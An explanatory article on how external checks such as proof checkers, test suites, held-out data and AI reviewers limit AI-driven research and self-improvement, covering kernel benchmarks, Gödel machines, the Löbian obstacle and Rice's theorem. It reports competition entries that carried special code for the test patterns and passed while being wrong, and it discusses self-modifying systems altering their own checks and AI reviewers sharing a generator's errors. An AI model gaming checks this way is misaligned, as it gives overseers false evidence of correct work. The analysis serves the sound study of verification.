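# How external verification limits AI-driven research improvement

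## External checks and the research claims they can settle

External verification means judging what an AI system proposes by a procedure the system does not control. The need for it has grown because AI systems now write proofs, design algorithms, tune the training of other models and edit their own code faster than people can read the results. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of computer code. Alpöge said no human could check a proof that long, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, so programs checked it. The winner of a public competition for fast numerical programs in the summer of 2026 was 107 times faster than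 the standard routine and passed every test the organisers ran. But when Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) tried it on new inputs in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, it failed on 155 of 1,050 test cases.

Both results had a machine's approval. What that approval is worth depends on the kind of check behind it.

### Propose, check, keep or discard

Most AI research systems run the same loop. A *generator*, the AI system, proposes a *candidate*, which may be a proof, program, training method or finding. A *check* (or *verifier*) then accepts, rejects or scores it. The loop keeps the candidates that pass, discards the rest and starts the next round from those it kept. A check makes a *false acceptance* when it passes a wrong candidate and a *false rejection* when it fails a right one.

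Suppose one candidate in a hundred is right, and the check passes all the right ones along with 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates the loop keeps 100 right results and 495 wrong ones, so about five in six of its "discoveries" are false. In general, if p is the share of right candidates, a the rate of false acceptance and r the rate of false rejection, the share of right results among those kept is

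p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

A faster generator produces more accepted candidates but doesn't change the fraction that are right. Cutting a, the rate at which the check passes wrong candidates, from 5% to 0.1% raises that fraction from 17% to 91%. If the check passes wrong candidates as readily as right ones, the fraction stays at p, the share that were right before the check. In this sense, the loop's output is no more reliable than its check. A very good generator may still be right most of the time under a useless check, but nobody could learn that from the check. Errors also accumulate, because each round builds on the last. If each kept change has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a chain of ten has no errors only about 35% of the time.

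An *external check* is one that does not depend on the generator's judgement and that the generator cannot alter. A test suite qualifies only while the generator cannot edit the tests. *Self-assessment*, in which a model judges its own output, does not qualify. A second copy of the same model with a fresh prompt is a borderline case because it runs separately but has the same training, and probably makes many of the same mistakes. When the generator and the check share a mistake, the loop can accept the error as a result and build on it. This is called *self-deception*, though it involves no intent. *Verified self-improvement* is a loop that keeps a change to a system only if the change passes an external check.

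### From proof checkers to a model's confidence

The external check that settles the most is a *proof checker*, a program, such as the kernel of the proof language Lean, that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms. Only a bug in the checker could make it accept an invalid proof. According to Hindustan Times, this is not a major worry because the kernel is small, programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to turn up in another. Two independent checkers accepted the Riemann proof, one in 27 minutes 42 seconds and the other in 3 minutes 15 seconds, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

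A proof checker cannot judge *statement fidelity*, which is whether the formal statement means the same thing as the informal claim. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, therefore certified both the statement and the proof in Alpöge's work, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Formalising proofs has also been slow. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn estimates that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes several days to several weeks of work, even when all the definitions are already in the computer.

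An *executable score* is a number that comes from running the candidate: tests passed, running time, or benchmark accuracy. It is exact only for the cases someone ran. *AutoKernel* (2026), a system that speeds up programs for graphics processors (GPUs), checks each candidate fairly carefully before timing it. It runs one small case that takes under a second, then eight to ten input configurations in three number formats, then extreme values, then the same input three times to see whether the output changes, and finally awkward dimensions such as 1,023.

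The scoring program can have bugs of its own. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) lists ten measurement errors over 19 experiments, each of which led to a confident but wrong conclusion before anyone caught it. One error made three correct programs look wrong by a factor of 10¹¹. Two others hid real results, and three real speed-ups became visible only after the repair. The easiest remedy seems to have been running a known-good program through the whole pipeline, which exposed four of the ten errors.

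A *held-out test* uses data or cases that played no part in producing or selecting the candidate. It is meant to catch *overfitting to the check*, a rise in the checked score without a matching rise in the quality the score is supposed to measure. Ranking it below an executable score is debatable, since it is often an executable score on fresh cases and can expose failures that the original cases missed. But its result is statistical and holds for cases that resemble the fresh ones, and the test loses its value if the loop uses it repeatedly.

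An *AI reviewer* is a separate model or agent that looks for errors. It can assess arguments and experimental designs that no program can score, but its verdict is still a judgement. Shah and Shrestha (2026) point out in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* that the reviewer's rate of false acceptance depends on the model and on the candidate under review, so someone has to measure it separately. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that if the reviewer and generator fail on the same cases, more work looks checked while hidden errors grow.

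The weakest check is the generating model's confidence in its own candidate. This check takes almost no extra compute, but the model can repeat its original mistakes when it reviews its work. For example, a model that misread a definition while writing a proof is likely to misread it again while grading the proof.

Physical experiments and human judgement do not fit neatly on this scale. Computing cannot replace the experiment for a claim about nature, and *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) puts the wait at months of experiments for a biological hypothesis and years of clinical trials for a drug candidate. Human experts can judge almost any claim, but their reliability varies and sometimes no qualified expert exists. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze turned to computer checking in 2020 because nobody else knew his area well enough to vouch for his argument, Spektrum reports,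 and he waited half a year for the answer. Checking the Riemann proof by machine took a day. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its million-dollar prize, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Some of that delay allows for things a proof checker does not supply, such as human understanding. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet, as ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reported.

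### How far a machine can check, by domain

| Domain | What a machine can check | How long it takes | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Whether every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms | Seconds for a short proof; minutes to days for 17 million lines, depending on the checker | Statement fidelity; whether the result matters; whether anyone understands it |
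| Software correctness | Whether the program compiles and gives the expected output on the test cases | Milliseconds for a compiler error, up to hours for a large test suite | Inputs outside the tests; requirements nobody wrote down |
| Program speed | Running time on one machine, for chosen input sizes | Seconds to minutes | Other hardware, sizes and workloads; whether the faster program is still right |
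| Machine-learning methods | Accuracy or error on held-out data after training | As long as the training run: minutes for a small model, weeks or more for a large one | Whether the gain survives at larger scale or on other data; whether the old method got equal tuning |
| Laboratory science | The data analysis, and agreement with a simulation | Minutes for the analysis; months to years for the experiment, as Cao and Yang estimate | Whether the simulation matches nature; whether the effect appears outside the laboratory |
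| Choice of research question | Very little: overlap with earlier papers, perhaps the expected cost | No fixed time; the answer may depend on work that nobody has done yet | Whether the question was worth asking |

Laboratory science and the choice of a research question are hard to check for different reasons. A drug trial is slow, but its criteria for success are known beforehand. Cao and Yang argue that a new concept has no such criteria, because the problems that would show its worth may not be expressible until the concept exists. Physicists, for example, adopted entropy for reasons other than improving a score they were already tracking.

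### A faster matrix-multiplication program

Matrix multiplication accounts for much of the computing in a language model, so a faster program for it is worth money. In *CUDA-L2*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, with speed as the main reward, to train a language model to write such programs. The programs are GPU kernels (unrelated to Lean's kernel) that multiply matrices of 16-bit (half-precision) numbers on NVIDIA's A100 chip. They cover 1,000 combinations of three matrix dimensions, each of which takes one of ten values from 64 to 16,384.

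Such a kernel is hard to test because computers round after each addition, so the order of the terms affects the last digits and two correct kernels can disagree. Su and colleagues avoid this problem by using random matrices whose entries are all 0 or 1. Every product is then 0 or 1, and every running total is a whole number that never falls. Half precision represents whole numbers up to 2,048 exactly, so a correct kernel must exactly match any entry whose true value is below 2,048. They ignore the larger entries, repeat the test on new random matrices and reject a kernel after a single mismatch.

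Passing the correctness test is good evidence that a kernel handles every term properly, because skipping a block of the matrix, reading the wrong column or counting a term twice would almost certainly make some entry wrong. In the timing test, the new kernel and a baseline ran in random order for at least 30 seconds after a 10-second warm-up. The new kernel was on average 22.0% faster than the default routine in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, but only 11.4% faster than the strongest baseline, a setting of NVIDIA's library that tries up to 100 algorithms and keeps the fastest. It did not beat that baseline on 207 of the 1,000 matrix sizes. When pauses between runs let the chip cool, the average gain over the same baseline rose to 15.9%. The measured speedup is therefore an average that depends on the baseline and the workload.

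Untested inputs are the most obvious gap. Even the smallest case, two 64-by-64 matrices, has 2 to the power 131,072 possible inputs. In the competition that Fountoulakis and colleagues audited, the task was QR factorisation, which splits a matrix into an orthogonal and an upper triangular one. The five leading entries had passed 22 test cases and 12 timed ones. On the audit's 1,050 cases, which used the organisers' own input generator and checker, all five failed at least once, from 3 times for the fourth-placed entry to 357 for the fifth. The slow standard routine never failed. Four of the five contained special code for the competition's own test patterns, and one of these processed only 768 of 1,024 columns when it detected a certain pattern. The audit did not cover CUDA-L2, and multiplication has fewer special cases than factorisation, so these failure rates do not carry over, but a fixed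 test set has the same weakness there. *OptiML* (2026), which describes another kernel-writing system, adds that a kernel can be right on one run and wrong on the next if two threads write in the wrong order.

The check also doesn't cover other hardware. The kernel is fast because it closely fits the chip it runs on. For one matrix size, Su and colleagues report a 15.2% gain when the kernel cuts the matrix into blocks 160 rows high, a 0.4% gain with 128 rows, and a 15.7% loss with 256. There is little reason to expect the same figures on a different GPU. The kernel's numerical results may also change, because matrix units of different designs handle rounding and special cases differently. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) reports that manufacturers seldom document these differences.

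The 0-and-1 test cannot measure numerical error, because it is designed to avoid rounding. For example, a kernel that keeps its running total in half precision returns 2,048 when it adds 4,096 ones in sequence. At 2,048 the gap between neighbouring numbers becomes 2, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. The test would ignore that entry because the true value is too large. During training, Su and colleagues did subtract a penalty for deviation from a 32-bit result, which discourages this sort of error without ruling it out.

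When the proposal is a new matrix multiplication scheme that needs fewer multiplications than the schoolbook method, the multiplication count alone does not settle how accurate the scheme is. *Improving the numerical stability of fast matrix multiplication* (2015) reports a search that found 479 schemes, all using 20 multiplications, with 208 different profiles of computation required and stability. A scheme with a worse profile was noticeably less accurate in practice. This is no reason to distrust fast schemes in general, because Demmel, Dumitriu and colleagues proved error bounds for a large class of them in *Fast matrix multiplication is stable* (2006).

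Proof can close some of these gaps, because a proven error bound, unlike a test set, covers every input that meets its assumptions. Formal libraries contain few such proofs so far. Fountoulakis and colleagues found only 13 results on numerical methods among roughly 182,000 in Mathlib. Exact arithmetic can also help. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs, edits an optimisation program that runs for about five hours on one GPU. The program outputs a bound on how fast the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two matrices must grow with their size. A separate step then recomputes the bound in exact fractions, which rules out rounding error as the source of the record.

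### Verifier's law and the price of checking

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei starts from tasks that are far easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By his criteria, a task is easy to verify when people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely match the quality of the solutions, and solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed. The computer scientist Karpathy similarly argues in *Verifiability* that AI automates what it can practise, which requires many fresh attempts and an automatic reward. Surveys of self-improving systems also find that systems with stronger checks improve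 more.

Wei qualifies the law by noting that people can make a task easier to check through prior work, such as writing an answer key or a good set of test cases, so a domain's place in the table above can change. Some solutions also take much longer to check than to propose. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits a population takes years. Wei also notes that overfitting is not a fault when the goal is a single object. If the problem is to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, an arrangement that fits does not have to work for any other case. A matrix kernel still has to generalise, because its users will run it on matrices that nobody has tried.

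The programmer Alperen Keles offers prime factorisation as a counterexample. An answer can be checked by multiplying the primes, but there is no known pattern for a model to learn, and a wrong answer doesn't show how wrong it is. Keles goes too far in saying that nothing essentially better than brute force exists, but no published method factors the large numbers used in cryptography in a feasible time. He proposes "verifiable progress" as the real limit. His example weakens the short form of the law more than the long one, because factorisation lacks the fifth of Wei's properties, a ranking of partial successes.

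For the economist Christian Catalini the question is what happens to prices. Catalini and colleagues write the cost of automating a task as its complexity divided by computing power times available knowledge, and the cost of verifying it as

c_H = w · t_fb / S

where w is the verifier's wage, t_fb the delay before the truth comes out (milliseconds for a compiler error, years for a venture investment) and S the verifier's experience. More computing power drives the cost of automation down and appears nowhere in the cost of verification. The share of tasks that machines can do cheaply therefore outgrows the share that people can afford to verify. Experts don't rescue the situation if their pay rises faster than their speed.

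This is a theoretical model without data, and part of its conclusion is built into its definitions. Once a machine can do a check, such as a unit test, the model reclassifies it as execution, so whatever remains under "verification" is human and scarce by definition. Proof checking is the obvious example of a check that does become less expensive as computing power grows, and the model classifies it as easy verification.

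Catalini's *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity*, published the day after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, applies the argument to research. He argues that when ideas are easy to generate, verification becomes the scarce resource. The time it takes depends on the field, from almost none in mathematics and software to years for a clinical trial. Until a long-shot idea is verified, it is worth only as much as the average long shot. The one exception he allows is a simulation good enough to replace the slow experiment. He also calls AI research instantly benchmarked and self-grading, the purest case of a loop that can run at machine speed. The kernel competition gives reason to doubt that, because all five leading entries had their benchmark results immediately and all five entries were faulty.

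### A check settles only what someone specified

Keles's second objection applies even to a perfect check. A computational check compares a candidate with facts that a person chose to write down, and two people would not write the same tests for the same system. A perfect prover does not supply the right theorems to prove. If software translates the theorems from ordinary language, the translation may also depend on a guess about what the author meant.

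An audit by Shah and Shrestha, two engineers at a healthcare company, shows how much the choice of checks can change the result. They ran a stricter set of checks on 2,638 GPU kernels that a language model had written and the source system's own pipeline had accepted. By their count, 62.1% broke at least one requirement. The usual test, which tries a few random inputs at one size and tolerates small differences, accepts 1,487 kernels that the stricter checks reject, and rejects 14 that they accept. The audit's headline figure is the 1,043 kernels (39.5%) that failed in a way no tolerance could excuse. But 868 of those failed the requirement that a kernel pass on an infinity or a "not a number" marker in the input as the original routine does. Without that requirement, the figure falls to 229, or 8.7%.

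A machine cannot determine whether the kernels that fail only this requirement are broken. Shah and Shrestha consider them broken because each is presented as a drop-in replacement for a specific routine, and suppressing an infinity can hide a failure in training. A user whose data never contain such values could reasonably disregard the requirement.

The objection is weaker in some fields than in others. Fountoulakis and colleagues argue that numerical linear algebra is unusually well placed to meet it, because error bounds define how accurate a result must be, published standards fix the arithmetic, and trusted libraries provide a reference. Their competition had a sound specification with two explicit tolerances, but its tests covered too few inputs, which more tests or a proof can fix. If the tolerances had been wrong for the purpose, a kernel could have met them on every input and still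 been useless.

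## What logic says about improvement accepted only on proof

The strictest form of verified self-improvement would keep a change only after proving that it helps. Schmidhuber (2003) presented a theoretical design for such a system in *Gödel Machines*. Rice's theorem (1953) and Löb's theorem (1955) limit what such a system can accept, though less than some recent work claims.

### The Gödel machine

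A Gödel machine runs a program with two parts. One part acts on the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other part searches for proofs about the whole program, including the search itself. The goal is to maximise a utility function, typically the expected sum of rewards from now until the end of the machine's life at time T:

u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The designer starts by writing axioms. The hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory. The reward axioms give the cost of each instruction and determine which inputs count as reward. The environment axioms restrict how the world may respond, for instance by assuming that its responses follow one of a certain set of probability distributions. The remaining axioms supply arithmetic and probability theory, define the utility function and reproduce the machine's initial code. The code can contain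 a copy of itself without circularity because a program can print its own text.

The proof searcher then runs small programs that write proofs. Such a program can add a line only by quoting an axiom, applying an inference rule to earlier lines or copying in an observed part of the memory, so it cannot write an invalid step. The search proceeds in phases. In phase i, it runs every program w whose prior probability P(w) is at least 2^−i, for up to 2^i · P(w) steps. Short programs get most of the running time, but every program eventually runs.

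The search looks for a theorem of one form:

utility of switching to the new code at time t₁ > utility of not switching

Once it has such a theorem, the machine checks that t₁ has not passed, waits until t₁, and transfers control to the new code. The new code may replace almost anything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that a change made in this way is "globally optimal" in the narrow sense that switching now is better than continuing to search, though the new code may not be the best possible. A machine that doesn't switch goes on searching, so the right-hand side of the inequality already includes any better rewrite it might find later. The machine only has to prove which utility is larger, not calculate either one. That may be easy if, say, the rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install.

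The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but for the guarantee to hold in the real world they must also be true. Axioms can be consistent and still wrongly describe a chip as free of errors or attach reward to the wrong input. A valid proof from a false axiom passes the check even if the rewrite it supports is harmful. Schmidhuber accepts that physical hardware makes errors and suggests a version in which theorems hold only with some probability.

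The machine must also ignore any improvement it can't prove useful. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, every consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic and that a program can list leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that if a rewrite has no proof of usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". This seems too quick, because people often adopt improvements based on experiments.

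The scheme has stayed theoretical largely because the initial search could take so long. Schmidhuber shows that this search takes at most a constant multiple of the time that the best proof-writing program needs, but the constant is about 1/P(w). If there are ten possible instructions and the best program is 20 instructions long, the constant is about 10²⁰. The machine could later make its search faster, but it would have to find the first improvements using the slow initial search.

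Someone also has to write the axioms. Whether a new training method will make a language model more accurate depends on the questions users will ask, and nobody has axioms for those. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later coding system, replaces proof with benchmark tests.

### The Löbian obstacle

The Gödel machine's check doesn't depend on the generator's judgement, but the machine can change the check after proving that the change helps. To approve a new proof searcher, the machine has to reason about proofs that don't exist yet.

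Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 draft paper, which Yudkowsky introduced in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Suppose a machine acts only after proving, in a formal system S, that the action is good. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule. It can't list the successor's actions in advance, so it needs a general result. For every statement φ on which the successor might act, it has to prove

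□φ → φ

where □φ means "S proves φ". In words: if S proves φ, then φ is true.

By Löb's theorem, S can prove this only for those statements φ that S proves anyway. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) gives the theorem as

□(□φ → φ) → □φ

The usual proof relies on a self-referring sentence ψ, which is equivalent to "if S proves ψ, then φ".

1. Suppose S proves □φ → φ.
2. If S proves ψ, then S also proves □ψ → φ, by the definition of ψ, and □ψ, because S can verify its own proofs. So S proves φ. This argument can itself be carried out in S, so S proves □ψ → □φ.
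3. From steps 1 and 2, S proves □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ. So S proves ψ, and therefore □ψ.
5. From steps 3 and 4, S proves φ.

Let φ be "0 = 1". A system that proved its own soundness for every statement would also prove that 0 = 1, and would be useless. So the first machine cannot prove in general that a successor using S is sound, even if the successor is sound. This limit is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

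The first machine can still check a particular proof that its successor hands over, but it has difficulty approving all of the successor's proofs in advance. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to the draft, points out that the machine can't even affirm the soundness of its own reasoning before the change. Schmidhuber's theorem still holds, because it concerns what follows once the machine has a proof. But it is unclear how often the machine could find a proof for a rewrite that would then act on its own proofs. Yudkowsky calls Schmidhuber's criterion for switching underspecified.

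The obstacle remains even though real machines can only write proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Suppose S proves, for every k above some number, that φ[k] is true if it has a proof of length at most k. Then φ[k] has such a proof for every sufficiently large k. So S cannot prove that its own proofs are sound at all lengths at once. It can do so for one fixed length by listing every proof up to that length, but the list grows exponentially with the length.

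Each known way around the obstacle has a drawback. A formal system can prove that a suitably weaker one is sound, so each machine could build a successor with weaker axioms, but each generation could then prove less than the one before. Another way is to let the successor look for proofs but not act on them. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests that for a self-modifying machine this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The machine could then improve its search for proofs but not the part that approves changes. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft also presents technical methods that avoid the obstacle, though they write that these only partly address the underlying puzzles.

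Probability may offer another way around the obstacle. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties when they modify themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, though these agents give up the certainty that made proof attractive.

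Yudkowsky wants proof because errors accumulate over a chain of self-modifications, and one of them could be catastrophic. A proof adds no separate risk at each step, provided its axioms are true. He therefore considers average scores on test problems unsuitable for judging changes such as those to the code that represents a system's goals.

He also concedes that the paper's content is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", and compares it to describing perfect chess with infinite computing power. One commenter objected that so many AI designs are possible that work on any one of them will probably turn out to be irrelevant. The objection has some force today, because systems that accept changes based on test scores never attempt the proof that Löb's theorem blocks and instead face the accumulating errors.

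### What Rice's theorem forbids

Rice's theorem limits what algorithms can decide about programs. Each program computes a *partial computable function*, which is undefined on any input where the program runs forever. Let P be a set of such functions that is neither empty nor the set of all of them. Then no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes belongs to P.

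The proof shows that such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is known to be unsolvable. Suppose the function that is undefined everywhere is outside P (if it is inside, swap P with its complement), and choose some function g in P. To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, write a new program that first runs M on w and then computes g on its own input. If M halts on w, the new program computes g, which is in P. Otherwise it computes the function that is undefined everywhere, which is not in P. Deciding whether the new program's function is in P would therefore decide whether M halts on w.

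The theorem covers only what a program computes. An algorithm can easily decide whether a program has at most 100 states, because that question is about the program's text. The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs, such as a proof that a program written to ignore its input and print 0 always prints 0. And a procedure can avoid ever giving a wrong answer, as long as it sometimes answers "don't know".

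Programmers can also write programs so that their properties can be proved. A loop could accept only candidates that come with a proof. It would reject some good candidates because they have no proof, or none that anyone could find, but Rice's theorem doesn't imply that it must accept any bad ones.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI system infallibly, completely and tractably, and calls this a structural necessity. For systems with unlimited inputs, the paper relies on the theorems of Rice and Gödel. For finite systems, it uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no procedure can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure.

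This is correct as a claim about one verifier for every possible system, but it doesn't rule out verifying a particular system. For one program and one property, a correct algorithm trivially exists, because either always printing "yes" or always printing "no" gives the right answer. The hard part is proving which answer is right. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a verifier can settle the question for one fixed finite system, though the computation would be intractable in the worst case. Schmidhuber similarly considers the infinite domains in Rice's theorem irrelevant to a machine that will encounter only finitely many events in its lifetime.

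Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to self-modification. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every system whether a safety property will survive the next change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting certificate. A counterexample is a program that must never output a number above 100, and whose last line replaces any larger number with 100. If the program can rewrite everything except that line, and nothing it writes can bypass that line, its behaviour can change indefinitely and the property still holds.

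He discusses designs like this one, including shielding, which blocks unsafe actions, and proof-carrying code, in which each program arrives with a proof. He says they sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. That is fair, but such designs aren't impossible, since engineers can build them by accepting a restriction. The more serious difficulty for large AI systems is probably writing the specification, because "safe" has no agreed formal definition that could take the place of P.

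### Faster search and wider acceptance

A system can get better at finding solutions that pass its check without any change in what the check can accept. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) separates this kind of improvement from expanding what can pass. A system's *native reach* is the set of tasks for which some solution would pass under its default permissions. Its *closure frontier* is the set for which some solution would pass under any permissions its interface allows. Neither set depends on how quickly the system finds the solutions.

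Better search leaves both sets unchanged. If an optional permission becomes the default, native reach can grow, but only up to the existing frontier. To solve a task beyond the old frontier, a system needs either a kind of record the old interface did not permit or a check that accepts something the old one would have rejected. Lu calls this result elementary. It is useful for showing what evidence a claim of new capability requires, since a higher benchmark score could come from improvement within the old frontier or beyond it.

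Lu demonstrates the difference with a small program-repair task. Each program is a tree that reads 4 or 8 true-or-false inputs and combines them in pairs until one output remains. Each junction can be AND, OR or XOR, and all of them start as AND. The repair agent has to change the junctions until the program matches a hidden target. With narrow permissions it may edit only the bottom row of junctions, and with full permissions it may edit all of them.

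One version of the agent submits candidates in a fixed order. The other uses the same order, but after each failure the checker returns an input on which the candidate was wrong. The agent then skips every later candidate that would fail on that input. Lu ran both versions on every reachable target under 16 orderings, which gave 36,864 paired runs.

| Inputs | Junctions the agent may edit | Targets within reach | Average checker calls, no feedback | Average checker calls, with feedback |
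|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Bottom row | 9 | 5.00 | 2.94 |
| 4 | All | 27 | 14.00 | 4.27 |
| 8 | Bottom row | 81 | 41.00 | 5.56 |
| 8 | All | 2,187 | 1,094.00 | 10.42 |

With eight inputs and full permissions, feedback cut the average number of calls by a factor of about 105, and no run with feedback needed more than 35 calls. The versions with and without feedback could reach the same 2,187 targets.

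Only a change of permissions widened the set, and search could never have done so. For example, the target "the first half of the inputs are all true, or the second half are all true" requires the answer "true" when the first half is all true and the second half is all false. Under the narrow permissions, the top junction is always AND, so both halves of the tree would have to output "true". The second half cannot, because AND, OR and XOR all output "false" when all their inputs are false. Therefore, no program that the agent is allowed to write can match this target.

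Wider permissions also made the search harder. The blind version averaged 41 checker calls with the narrow permissions and 1,094 with the full ones. Feedback reduces checker calls but not total computing, because the agent still has to examine the candidates it skips. The experiment used no neural network, and the checker compared each program with a complete table of correct answers, which a software repository almost never has.

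Similarly, a faster proof search lets a Gödel machine find more of the provable improvements within its lifetime, but the machine can't adopt an improvement whose benefit doesn't follow from its axioms until someone adds an axiom.

Lu also considers checks that are sometimes wrong. If each run of a check is right at least two-thirds of the time and the runs are independent, a majority vote over N runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), so 83 runs are enough for an error rate below 1%. The vote makes the check more reliable without changing what it accepts. The result doesn't cover repeated calls to an AI reviewer whose errors are correlated, and agreement between such calls doesn't establish that the reviewer is right.

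### Models and compilers built to be provable

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed, hand-written verifier that the answer is right. The verifier may query the model over several rounds. It must be *sound*, meaning that for every input and every wrong answer, the chance of acceptance stays below a small fixed limit, even against a model with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the verifier. A badly trained model can therefore fail to prove its answers, but it can't push the chance of a wrong answer being accepted above that limit.

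They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000, which has a short proof. For example, the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, because 6 divides both and 6 = 18 − 12, so any number that divides both 12 and 18 must also divide 6. A small language model with 6.3 million parameters, trained only to answer, was right 99.8% of the time but proved nothing. After training on records of successful exchanges with the verifier, the model was right 98.8% of the time and proved its answer 60.3% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning on the verifier's verdicts raised the share of proved answers to 78.3%. When the training records also included intermediate steps of the calculation, the model proved its answer 96.0% of the time and was right 98.6% of the time.

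In the best version, about 2.6% of answers were right but unproved, so the verifier rejected them. Accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points. In principle, such verifiers exist for very many problems, including every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. But someone has to write a verifier for each task, and the task needs an exact definition of a right answer.

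Compilers offer a way to apply proof to self-improvement. A compiler translates a program into machine code, and a verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that the translation always behaves like the original. Since a compiler is itself a program, the proof also applies when it compiles itself. By induction, every later version in the chain is correct too. CakeML, a verified compiler, already compiles itself. CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, can't, because it compiles C but is written in the language of the proof system Rocq.

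This construction avoids the Löbian obstacle because the theorem is about translation, so nobody has to prove in advance that a later version's proofs are sound. But recompiling an unchanged compiler soon stops helping, because if it always makes the same choices, the second round produces the same machine code as the first. Some researchers in formal verification therefore propose a compiler that also searches many alternative translations in parallel, with a proof that whichever one it chooses is correct.

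The proof would still cover only the properties in the specification. Two translations can give the same outputs but take different amounts of time, and the timing can reveal secret data to another program on the same machine. If a compiler serves several customers, its choice between two correct translations of one customer's program could even leak another customer's code. One remedy is to specify a set of acceptable behaviours in advance, each with fixed rules about what it may depend on, and let the compiler choose only from that set.

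### What these theorems leave to measurement

None of these theorems gives an error rate. Rice's theorem implies that any procedure that always answers must be wrong about some programs, but among the programs it is actually given, it could be wrong about one in a billion or about half. Löb's theorem doesn't estimate how many useful changes a real system would miss if it required proof. The 96.0% in the divisor experiment and the 10.42 calls in the repair task came from running the systems, and neither figure is strong evidence about a coding agent in an ordinary software project. Learning how often such an agent's accepted changes are wrong requires examining a sample of them.

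## What statistics says about choosing among many candidates

A check's error rate means little without knowing how often the generator is right. For a check that passes every right candidate, the earlier formula for the share of accepted candidates that are right shortens to

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of all candidates that are right and f the rate of false acceptance. If 1% of candidates are right, the result is about 3% for a check that passes 30% of the wrong ones, 34% for one that passes 2% and, as before, 91% for one that passes 0.1%.

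The same formula gives the odds that an accepted candidate is right as p/(1 − p) divided by f, so halving f doubles the odds. Accepted candidates are more often right than wrong only if f is below p/(1 − p), which is about 1% here. Harder problems have a lower p, so a loop that moves on to them needs a stricter check. If only one candidate in 10,000 is right and the check passes 2% of wrong candidates, 0.5% of accepted candidates are right.

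Adding a second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If each check passes 2% of wrong candidates, the two together pass 0.04%, and the share of right results among those that pass rises from 34% to 96%. If both checks pass the same wrong candidates, the share stays at 34%.

### Drawing more samples

A common way to use extra computing power is to generate answers until one passes the check. Each attempt is either right and accepted (probability p), wrong and accepted (probability (1 − p)f, where f is the chance that the check accepts a wrong answer), or rejected, which leads to another attempt. The first accepted answer is therefore right with probability p / (p + (1 − p)f). Allowing more attempts raises the chance that some answer passes, but doesn't change the probability that the accepted answer is right.

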